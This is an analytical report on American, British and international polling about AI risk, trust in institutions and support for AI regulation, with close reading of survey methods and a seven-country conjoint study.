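Democrats have less confidence in the government than Republicans do, but they are more supportive of giving it a role. This fits the idea that Democrats are criticising the current administration for doing too little. Comparing the parties can't rule out that, within each party, the people with the least confidence in the government are also the least supportive of regulation, because Democrats' general preference for more regulation of business could outweigh any such effect.

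In Anthropic's survey, the heaviest users of AI, who used it daily both at work and at home, trusted every institution, including AI companies and the government, more than the general public did. Yet 74% of them wanted government involvement, almost the same as the 71% of people overall. General trust in institutions therefore appears to have little to do with whether people want the government involved.

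People might also want someone other than the government to apply the rules. The high trust in independent experts supports this, as does Vigers and Lall's finding that far more people want safety tests run by experts than by the government. But independent bodies are less popular as remedies than their trust ratings would suggest. In Anthropic's survey, 29% picked independent watchdogs with real power when asked to choose up to three things that would do most to ensure AI benefits humanity. In YouGov's British poll, 42% supported independent audits before release, while 61% supported stricter government regulation.

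The two sets of results are compatible if people see different jobs for experts and governments. Experts can test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but only a government can force a company to hand over the model for testing or stop it from releasing one that fails. Voters who think officials know little about AI can without contradiction want officials to require the tests and others to run them. This is an inference, because no poll described here asked the same people about each step separately.

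Legal liability is more popular than independent watchdogs. In Anthropic's survey, 47% chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm, more than any other option, and 64% of Britons supported it in the YouGov poll. Liability doesn't require regulators to predict which model will be dangerous. Someone who is harmed can sue, and a court decides afterwards who pays. That could appeal to people who think regulators are slow or too close to the companies.

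But many people want both liability and regulation. In the British poll, the shares supporting liability and stricter government regulation add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of respondents supported both. Americans also don't seem to have much confidence in the courts. Gallup puts it at 27% for the Supreme Court and 17% for the criminal justice system, although neither would normally hear a first claim for damages. Liability also offers little protection against the worst outcomes, because a company that can compensate a hospital for a cyberattack still could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

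The simplest explanation, that people choose the government as the lesser evil, fits only some of the polls. It fits Verasight's results well, since respondents preferred the government to the companies by about three to one on who should have the final say. It also fits Anthropic's survey, though the government led by only five points. But Pew found more doubt about the government than about companies, and in Morning Consult's survey the federal government's net score was 14 points lower than that of AI companies. If people simply preferred whichever institution they distrusted less, we would expect them to favor the companies in those two polls.

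The polls that favour companies used different questions. Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to *use* AI responsibly, which for a government could include spying on people or selecting targets. Pew asked whether the government would be effective and whether companies would be responsible, so its two figures measure different doubts, about the government's competence and about companies' motives. Verasight asked who should decide when the government and a company disagree. A person can think that the government would misuse AI and regulate it badly, and still object to a company deciding a dispute in which it is involved.

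## Which groups and countries are most worried?

In the summer of 2023, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI. AIPI reported that 78% of Republican and 75% of Democratic voters believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Three years later, Democrats are clearly more worried. In a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

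### How far have the parties moved apart?

A three-point Republican lead in 2023 had become a 24-point Democratic lead by 2026, but the two questions differed. The 2023 question was about human existence, while the 2026 question covered every risk of AI, including lost jobs and deepfakes. The cutoffs probably differ too. The 76% of all voters whom AIPI described as believing in the threat included people who were only somewhat concerned, while the 2026 figures include only people who chose "very serious".

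The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Because most people in each group meet this low cutoff, the similar percentages could hide a large difference in how alarmed the parties are.

A fairer test is to follow one question over time. Pew has done this by party and YouGov by ideology.

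| Question | 2023 | Latest | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (September 2026) | 20 points |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% | Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% (June 2025) | 14 points |

The Pew figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Pew Research Center, 2025). When the question wording stayed the same, the swing was 14 to 20 points, so the change of question could account for roughly a quarter to a half of the apparent 27-point swing. This estimate is rough because liberals and conservatives are usually further apart than Democrats and Republicans, which makes the first swing look large, and because the second series stops 15 months before the Economist poll.

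The two series also differ in which political group's concern changed most. In Pew's, Republicans' concern fell by nine points while Democrats' rose by five. In YouGov's, conservatives' concern hardly changed while liberals' rose by 19 points. Republicans may have become more relaxed about AI in everyday life without changing their minds about extinction.

Other polls from 2026 found party gaps ranging from 6 to 22 percentage points. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. In a May poll, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a polling group run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put a similar question to a probability sample of 2,140 adults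 in late September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans agreed.

Democrats gave almost the same answer in those last two polls, while the Republican share was 14 points lower in September. Some Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer. But YouGov used an opt-in panel, and 2% of its respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% of AP-NORC's, so part of the difference probably comes from the polls themselves.

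### Why are Democrats now more worried?

The usual explanation for the partisan gap is the change of president. The Washington Times (2026) notes that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, and that the gap opened under an administration that promotes AI through deregulation and new infrastructure. People often follow their party's leaders on subjects they know little about. The parties also switched positions on whether the government can regulate AI, and by March 2025 more Democrats trusted the European Union than the United States to do so effectively (54% to 36%).

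President Trump's enthusiasm for AI has probably reassured Republicans, and dislike of him has probably alarmed Democrats. Independents offer a rough test, since they should resemble Democrats if only the first is true and Republicans if only the second is. In an April 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI, which put both among the most negative groups and fits the first explanation. In YouGov's May poll, 69% of independents thought AI was moving too fast, almost the same as the Republican share, which fits the second. In the September poll for The Economist, independents were in between, though closer to Democrats.

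The environment may also play a part. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans in a 2025 survey thought AI would do the environment more harm than good. Labow reports that the parties differ over whether the government should prioritize reducing AI's environmental harm, but give similar priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

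Concern about AI's environmental impact can't explain much by itself. EPIC found Democrats more concerned than Republicans about the environmental impact of every industry in the survey, and the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. Worry about electricity and water is also a poor reason to expect human extinction, the risk that liberals became so much more concerned about. It could still have an indirect effect if people who come to dislike AI for one reason give gloomier answers to every question about it.

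In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 46% of Republicans expected AI to affect them positively and 28% negatively, while Democrats and independents were more likely to expect a negative effect. Republicans' optimism may make them less worried, because people who expect to gain from AI have a reason to hope that the warnings are exaggerated.

### Young adults have caught up

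Older Americans used to be much more wary of AI than younger ones. The table shows the share of each age group that felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
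| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Among people over 30, nearly all the increase in concern came between 2021 and 2023, and concern among those aged 50 to 64 has since fallen by 12 points. Concern among adults under 30 has risen by 16 points in two years. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups shrank from 20 points in 2024 to four in 2026. The share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11% over five years.

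These groups are small, so year-to-year changes are uncertain. Pew interviewed 3,488 adults in June 2026. If about 500 of them were under 30, the margin of error on the change since 2025 would be about six points, and larger after weighting. The eight-point rise since 2025 therefore barely exceeds the margin of error, but the 16-point rise since 2024 is well above it.

Jobs are one likely reason. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, Generation Z, the youngest adults, was the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. But the share of people aged 30 to 49 who expected fewer jobs also rose, from 66% to 74%, and their general concern went up by just four points. Perhaps the prospect of fewer jobs worries people more when they haven't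 yet started a career. Young adults also have other complaints. In Pew's February survey, a quarter of them thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought chatbots hurt it, a much closer split than among older people.

In the same survey, adults under 30 were also the most likely to think AI would affect them negatively over the next 20 years (37%, compared with 28% to 30% in the older groups). YouGov's poll of late May and early June seems to contradict this, because it found younger adults particularly likely to expect a positive effect on their own lives. Pew's result deserves more weight here, since opt-in panels like YouGov's are least accurate for people under 30. The age bands may also explain part of the difference, because people in their thirties and forties were the most optimistic group in Pew's survey (26% expected a positive effect on themselves).

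These findings don't show that young adults are more afraid of a catastrophe. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and someone who can't find a first job may be very concerned about AI without thinking about extinction. Pew found almost no difference by age on the speed of development, which is closer to the safety debate. In every age group, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

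### Men, women, education and income

Women are gloomier about AI than men, but the largest difference is in how many of them are hopeful. Gottfried and colleagues report these results from February 2026:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on society | 22% | 11% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 36% | 43% |
| Expect a positive effect on themselves | 29% | 17% |
| Expect a negative effect on themselves | 27% | 33% |
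| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |

Men were twice as likely as women to expect good results for society, but only seven percentage points less likely to expect bad ones. Reporting only the share who expect bad results would make men and women look fairly similar.

One possible reason is that men get more out of the technology. Men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%), but men are more likely to use them daily, and 35% of men think chatbots help their productivity, compared with 25% of women. In June 2025, YouGov found that 19% of men and 7% of women had used AI to help with coding. However, Pew found an even larger gap between men and women among AI experts, all of whom work with the technology or study it, so lack of experience can't be the only reason women are less optimistic.

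The evidence on education is mixed. In the Fox News poll, 60% of women without a college degree viewed AI unfavourably, making them one of the most negative groups. But in Anthropic's large American survey, the fear that AI would destroy jobs rose with education. Both results can be right, because a lawyer, for example, may like using AI to summarise documents and still worry that it will soon do the rest of her job.

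Income is more clearly related to optimism. In Pew's February survey, 23% of people with upper incomes expected AI to be good for society and 33% expected it to be bad. The figures were 14% and 40% for people with lower incomes, who were also more than twice as likely to be unsure.

Asian Americans stand out more than any income group. They were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to help them personally than to hurt them (41% to 20%). Pew found that they were still more optimistic after accounting for gender, age, income and education. These results cover only Asian adults who speak English.

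### Frequent users and people who know a lot

People who use AI often are much more hopeful about it than other people. In March 2025, YouGov found that 56% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on society, compared with 19% of everyone else. A year later, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects, compared with 47% of all Americans.

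Yet in late 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than others that it would end the human race. MarketingProfs reported that 49% of them were concerned, compared with 36% of all adults. In the two years since, concern among all adults has risen to nearly 49%.

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they describe different people. About 30% of Americans must have been weekly users for the March 2025 figures to average out to the national result of 30% positive. In the late 2024 survey, only 12% claimed to know a great deal about AI, according to YouGov. Many people use a chatbot every week without thinking they know much about how it works.

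The questions were also about different outcomes. Someone who thinks AI will probably cure diseases and make work easier, but also sees a 5% chance that it will kill everyone, would expect a positive effect on society and still be concerned about extinction. Superforecasters hold views of roughly this kind. They were more optimistic than AI experts about AI's overall effect, but thought a deadly or very costly accident was more likely.

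Knowing more about AI may also make people more willing to give an opinion. In its February survey, Pew asked people about AI's effect on society and grouped them by how much they had heard or read about AI.

| Heard or read about AI | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 20% | 32% | 39% | 8% |
| A little | 13% | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| Nothing | 10% | 14% | 25% | 50% |

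People who had heard a lot were more likely to be positive than those who had heard a little, but nearly as likely to be negative. Most of the additional positive answers seem to come from people who would otherwise have been unsure. If the same is true of questions about extinction, better-informed people will express more concern partly because fewer of them answer "not sure".

The 49% could also be a product of sampling error or careless answers. The group was 12% of 1,110 respondents, or about 133 people, so its margin of error was at least 8.5 points. Careless answers could matter even more, because someone who rushes through an online survey choosing the strongest answer each time will claim to know a great deal about AI and to be very concerned about extinction. If a fifth of the group, about 27 people, had done this, only 36% of the others would have needed to be concerned to produce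 the published 49%, and 36% is also the national figure. Those 27 people would be 2.4% of the whole sample, less than the 8% of respondents who habitually said yes in Pew's test of opt-in panels. The extra concern among knowledgeable people may be real, but this survey is weak evidence for it.

It's hard to know whether frequent use of AI makes people hopeful or hopeful people choose to use AI often. The differences by age are a reason to doubt that use alone makes people much more hopeful. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (48%). Among people aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected a negative effect.

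### Other countries

Americans appear to be among the more worried people in the world. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked.

This comparison measures general mood, not belief in catastrophic risk or trust in AI companies. A country where few people are "more concerned than excited" may contain many who think AI could cause a catastrophe but expect to benefit from it in the meantime, as some frequent users in the United States do. GlobeScan's international finding that global companies are among the least trusted institutions is more relevant to trust in AI companies, but it covers companies of every kind.

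Worry about AI has been growing in Britain. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, during a week of prominent warnings about the technology, so the poll may show more worry than it would have a month earlier. In the same month, Ipsos (2026) reported that British anxiety about technology had reached a record level, but this result covers technology in general and may include worries about social media or children's phones.

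Many Britons worry about AI but still use it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of them use it every week, and that privacy and trust are among their main concerns. Hale reported that three in five also view AI companies unfavourably. Similarly, about half of Americans use chatbots, and about seven in ten expect AI to make their personal information less secure, far more than the 45% who were concerned about extinction in YouGov's spring poll. In both countries, much of the worry is about ordinary harms that people can already imagine happening to them.

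### Why rankings of countries are unreliable

Many international surveys take place online, which leaves out few people in a rich country where nearly everyone uses the internet. In poorer countries, online panels tend to over-represent urban, better-educated and higher-income people, who are often the best placed to benefit from AI.

Surveying only city dwellers can distort a national result by a large amount. Suppose that 40% of a country's adults live in cities and 60% in the countryside, and that 30% of city dwellers and 50% of rural adults are worried about AI. The true national figure is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50, or 42%, but a survey that reached only city dwellers would report 30%. Weighting by age and sex wouldn't correct this. Such a survey could instead overstate worry if city dwellers had heard more about the dangers. The American results suggest that understating it is more likely,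 since people with upper incomes were the most hopeful.

People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Respondents in some countries readily choose "very concerned", while those in others prefer the middle of the scale or avoid disagreeing with an interviewer. If people elsewhere chose Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", more readily than Americans do, their country would look less concerned even if they held the same beliefs about AI. Translation can also affect the results, because the word used for "concerned" may suggest mild interest in one language and something closer to fear in another.

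Respondents may have different technologies in mind. When Pew asked Americans what they first associate with AI, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Concern could be higher in one country than in another simply because more people there think of killer robots.

As with opt-in panels, trends are safer to compare than levels, because the way people in a country use answer scales probably changes little from one year to the next. Rankings within a country also help, because even someone who calls every threat "very serious" can be asked whether AI or nuclear war is worse. A more demanding method is to have everyone rate the same short description of a person's worries about AI before rating their own. If people in one country call that person "very worried" and people in another say "a little worried", researchers can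 measure the difference in how the two groups use the scale and adjust their other answers for it.

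## Which policies do people support, and do fear and distrust explain that support?

Most Americans, including majorities of both parties, want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March 2026. In it, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Those who answered "too little" included 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans.

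In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked more simply whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 74% thought it was not. Neither question specified what the extra regulation would be, so it could mean anything from labels on AI-made videos to a ban on building certain systems.

### From guardrails to a ban

Support falls as the measures get stricter.

| Measure | Poll | In favour |
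|---|---|---|
| The US should establish guardrails for AI systems | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 91% call it important |
| Companies must meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% (9% oppose) |
| Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Nearly three-quarters |
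| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| Never develop superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 30% |

Almost everyone supports guardrails, partly because the word commits them to little. Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute found more than twice as much support for a pause until systems are proven safe as Quinnipiac later found for stopping until they are evaluated. These results are harder to reconcile because Quinnipiac's condition was easier to meet.

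The question format probably explains most of the gap. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate each approach separately, and the published totals include people who only somewhat supported an approach. Support for a pause and support for heavily regulated development add up to nearly 140%, so more than a third of the sample must have backed both. Quinnipiac made people choose one of four courses for American AI companies, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News also found that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Evidently, many people would accept a pause but prefer something milder.

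The 30% who would never develop superhuman AI are only part of the opposition to building it under present conditions. Another 34% or so wanted companies to develop it only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Just 16% were content to leave its development to normal business processes or wanted it as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals rather than far surpass them, 56% wanted a ban or proof of safety first, not much less than the 64% for superhuman AI. If extinction were people's main reason for caution, one might expect a bigger difference.

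Most Americans also think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% held this view, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 64% thought it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. The near absence of "not sure" answers in the AP-NORC poll probably explains this difference better than a softening of opinion over the summer.

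### When safety has a price

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards named slower development as a downside, but 77% of respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop anyway. The 86% result is therefore weak evidence of what people would give up for safety.

Lost innovation is a more serious drawback, and support is lower when pollsters mention it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. The question itself included these reasons. Among people who took a side, 70% chose strict regulation.

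Californians, who have more to lose than most if the industry suffers, also put safety first. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) commissioned YouGov to survey 1,601 adults in summer 2025 for the *Carnegie California AI Survey*. A majority wanted to prioritise safety over innovation, although 70% thought AI was important to the country's economic growth and competitiveness. More than a fifth of the sample must have held both views, and their preference for safety can't come from thinking that AI has no economic value.

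President Trump has argued against slowing AI down, saying China could gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But respondents rated each aim separately. Someone who thinks competition with China is only somewhat important might still stop supporting a safety rule if persuaded that it would give China the lead.

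Bryson Gillette found more interest in competition. When asked about possible benefits of superhuman AI, 59% of respondents called competing with other countries a good reason to develop it, and 19% called it a bad one. But 66% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop it. At least a quarter of respondents must have accepted both reasons, and we can't tell from the survey which they would have put first.

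A direct test would be to ask people whether they would still support a safety rule if it meant that Chinese companies built the most powerful AI first. Some respondents might still reject the premise, since the United States and China could agree to slow down together.

### What overall percentages can show about fear

If fear explains support for safety standards, frightened people should support them more than calm people do. The totals from the September Quinnipiac University Poll show the possible range of that difference, but not its exact size.

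In that poll, 86% of adults supported independent standards and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Even if everyone who was concerned supported the standards, another 13% of adults must have supported them too. The other 27% of adults were unconcerned, or in a few cases gave no answer, so at least 48% of that group (13 out of 27) supported the standards.

At the other extreme, if all of the unconcerned supported the standards, then 86 − 27 = 59% of adults were both concerned and supportive, which is 81% of the concerned group.

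| Possible link between concern and support | Support among the concerned | Support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as the totals allow | 100% | 48% |
| None | 86% | 86% |
| Reversed as far as the totals allow | 81% | 100% |

The same totals could thus arise if support were 52 points higher among people who are concerned than among those who aren't, or if it were 19 points lower. The second case is unlikely, but the published percentages don't rule it out. Similarly, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, at least 12% of adults supported the standards without sharing that distrust.

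At least 43% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not choose the strictest policy, which was to stop AI development.

To see whether fear of AI is linked to support for regulation, pollsters have to compare the same people's answers about both. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people what impact they expected AI to have on the country over the next ten years. Among those who expected a very negative impact, 83% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and bad and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

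People who are more pessimistic about AI are more likely to want more regulation, and the gap between the extremes is large, at 40 percentage points. But pessimists don't account for most of the demand. Those expecting a very negative impact were 22% of the sample, and 83% of them said "too little", so they contributed about 18 points of the 65% total. People expecting equal good and bad contributed another 18 points because there were more of them, and the very positive group contributed three.

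If everyone had answered like the most hopeful group, 43% would still have wanted more regulation. That figure is uncertain because the group had only about 93 people, which gives a margin of error of at least ten points. It also reflects expectations of any kind of harm, so it doesn't show the effect of fearing catastrophe specifically.

Changes over time are also consistent with a weak link between pessimism about AI and support for regulation. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Over the same period, the share who thought the government was not doing enough rose only from 69% to 74%, or from 82% to 85% among people with an opinion. Demand for regulation may have risen so little because it was already high.

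### Individual answers from seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared individuals' views of AI with their support for regulating it. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults from its online panels, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" for human society. They also rated how predictable its consequences were and how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation.

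Average support for regulation was 5.28 out of 7, where 4 is neutral. Country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40. Support was high even though people weren't especially frightened; in most countries, they leaned towards seeing AI as an opportunity.

Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a regression, which estimates how support varies with one characteristic while holding the others constant. It included age, gender, education, income, occupation, country, knowledge of AI, ideology, and trust in governments and technology firms. People who saw AI as more of a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation (with a margin of error of about 0.15 points) than otherwise similar people who saw it as more of an opportunity. This is a moderate effect, about as large as the difference in support between people with high and low education.

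It leaves most of the support unexplained, though. Because the overall average was 5.28 and seeing AI as a risk added at most 0.63, a person of average characteristics who saw AI as an opportunity would have scored at least

5.28 − 0.63 = 4.65,

which is still on the supportive side of the scale. Fear therefore seems to make people support regulation more strongly, but many would support it anyway.

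The simple correlation between seeing AI as a risk and supporting regulation was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.012, so the perception of risk accounted for about 1% of the variation in support. This figure is probably too low for two reasons:

- **Differences between countries:** Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulation, which weakens the correlation when all seven countries are combined.
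- **Careless answers:** About 39% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. If all of them had answered at random, the correlation among the rest would be roughly 0.11 / 0.61, or 0.18, which would still account for only about 3% of the variation.

The relationship also isn't linear. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity were 0.21 points less supportive than people who saw an opportunity. Some of them may have had no strong opinion about AI and chosen the middle answer throughout. People who found AI's consequences unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less supportive of regulation (a correlation of −0.07).

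Distrust of the industry does not seem to explain support for regulation. If it did, people with low trust in technology firms would support regulation most, but those with high trust scored 0.13 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. When Lundgren and Tallberg instead counted everyone who scored 5 or more as a supporter, people with high trust were clearly more likely to be supporters. Trust in government made no clear difference in either analysis.

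Lundgren and Tallberg did not specify this analysis before collecting the data, though they did specify their main experiment. The question about risk covered any harm to society, so it can't show whether people who fear extinction differ from those who fear unemployment in their support for regulation. The survey measured support by asking whether people agreed that AI "requires regulation", which may overstate support because some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

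### What people chose when proposals conflicted

The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. This shows how much each feature affects their choices. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed to strengthen either technological innovation or people's safety against harms from AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

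The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Technology firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |
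| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

These numbers make the preference for safety look smaller than it was. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57%, the gap must have been 12.5 / 0.57, or about 22 points, which means about 61% chose the safety proposal and 39% the innovation proposal. The same calculation for the United States gives about 65% to 35%, reasonably close to the 70% in the Rutgers poll.

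Who would write the rules mattered much less. When one proposal had the government write them and the other had technology firms do it, Americans chose the government version only about 52% or 53% of the time. The AI Policy Institute found a much larger lead for government-led standards (62% to 24%), but its question also had the companies evaluate themselves, which the experiment left out. People may also pay less attention to who writes a rule when they can see what it is for.

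Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with little trust in technology firms more strongly preferred rules developed by the government, though even people with high trust in the firms slightly preferred the government. Distrust was therefore related to who people wanted to make the rules, but it did not predict whether they wanted rules at all.

People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety to innovation more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. This preference was also stronger among people who expected AI to affect them badly and among those who found its consequences unpredictable. But finding the consequences unpredictable was not associated with greater support for regulation in general, which suggests that preference for safety and support for regulation have different sources.

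In the regression, higher education and higher income were each associated with greater support for regulation. But in the experiment, a safety purpose added 8.5 points less for respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than for those with none of the three. Well-off people seem more willing to regulate AI but less willing to put safety before innovation, so a poll about regulation alone can't measure how much people care about safety.

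Safety added 13.7 points for warfare and 12.1 for the workplace, a difference small enough to be chance. If people had been thinking about catastrophe, safety should have counted for much more in warfare. This is a rough check, and the experiment didn't include AI that could kill millions, but people seem to prefer safety whatever is at stake.

People who worry about losing an AI race to China should prefer international rules to national ones, because international rules would restrain China too. Americans showed no such preference. They may not worry much about the race, or they may doubt that China would keep an agreement.

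### Does fear cause the support?

The experiment randomised the proposals, so it shows that a safety purpose makes people more likely to choose a proposal. It did not randomise fear, so the finding that fearful people value safety more is a correlation that could have several explanations.

Supporting regulation could lead people to fear AI. A person who already believes that governments should restrain large companies may find warnings about AI convincing because the warnings support that belief. Another person could favour regulation because a politician they follow does, and then come to fear AI after hearing the politician's speeches.

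Something else could also cause both views. People who follow the news closely might hear more about both AI's dangers and proposals to control it. Anxious people might see more risk in general and want more protection from it. The regression adjusted for education and a short test of knowledge about AI, but not for anxiety or news habits.

The survey itself can also create a link between fear and support for regulation. Respondents rated AI's risk shortly before they rated the need for regulation, and someone who has just called AI a risk may feel inconsistent opposing its regulation. High numbers meant more risk on one scale and more regulation on the other, so a respondent who tended to choose high numbers would have seemed both fearful and supportive.

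A small correlation between fear and policy support is weak evidence that fear has little effect. A single question measures fear imperfectly, and measurement error usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. Years of news coverage could also have raised fear, and with it support, across the whole population, without leaving much difference between individuals today.

A better test would give randomly chosen participants information that makes them more worried about AI, then compare their policy views with those of the other participants. The comparison could still mislead if the information also gave them a separate reason to support regulation, such as an example of a company behaving badly.

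### Jobs, privacy, children and big companies

People can want strict rules for AI without thinking about catastrophe. Polls can test, at least roughly, whether each of the more familiar worries explains support for such rules.

CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,500 adults in March and found that those who expected AI to cause job losses were more supportive of restrictions, as we would expect if people support regulation to protect jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers was about as popular a priority as human control. In California, Klaus and colleagues found that 69% supported policies to protect workers from displacement by AI.

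Older adults support AI regulation more than young adults do, though young adults are more likely to expect AI to reduce job opportunities. This is the opposite of what we would expect if worry about jobs drove support for regulation in general. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest generation. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher on support for regulation than those under 35. They also found no clear difference between occupations. Young adults were more supportive when the policy was specifically about jobs. In California, 58% of adults under 30 strongly supported protecting workers, compared with about half of older adults. Worry about jobs may therefore explain support for protecting workers better than support for regulation as a whole.

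People who worry mainly about the privacy of their data probably want companies to disclose how they use AI, and probably care less about tests for dangerous capabilities. Privacy was the most common worry in the California survey, where 72% ranked it among the risks that concerned them most and 59% did not trust companies to protect their personal data. Rutgers found that 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, 17 points more than the share who wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks. Someone who wants only a privacy law would still tell a pollster that the government has done too little.

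If concern for children were the main reason people support these policies, parents should support them more than other adults of the same age do, and age limits on chatbots should be more popular than tests of advanced models. None of these surveys compared parents with other people, so they can't test this explanation. Concern for children could plausibly explain at least some of the support, because a parent can observe a child's use of a chatbot much more easily than a company's safety tests.

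If people supported regulation because they dislike big companies, those who distrust technology firms would be the most eager to regulate, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not find this. Dislike of big companies would also lead people to support exempting small developers and breaking up large ones. Among Californians, 68% thought large companies would benefit from AI and 35% thought small ones would, but people can expect large companies to gain without wanting to punish them.

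Most people probably have several of these worries at once. Bryson Gillette asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and between 61% and 66% of respondents said yes to each, including 66% for extinction and 65% for concentration of power. For expert-level AI, 61% said the same of mass unemployment, close to the shares for the other risks on that list. The similar figures suggest that many respondents were expressing a general unease about AI rather than weighing each danger separately.

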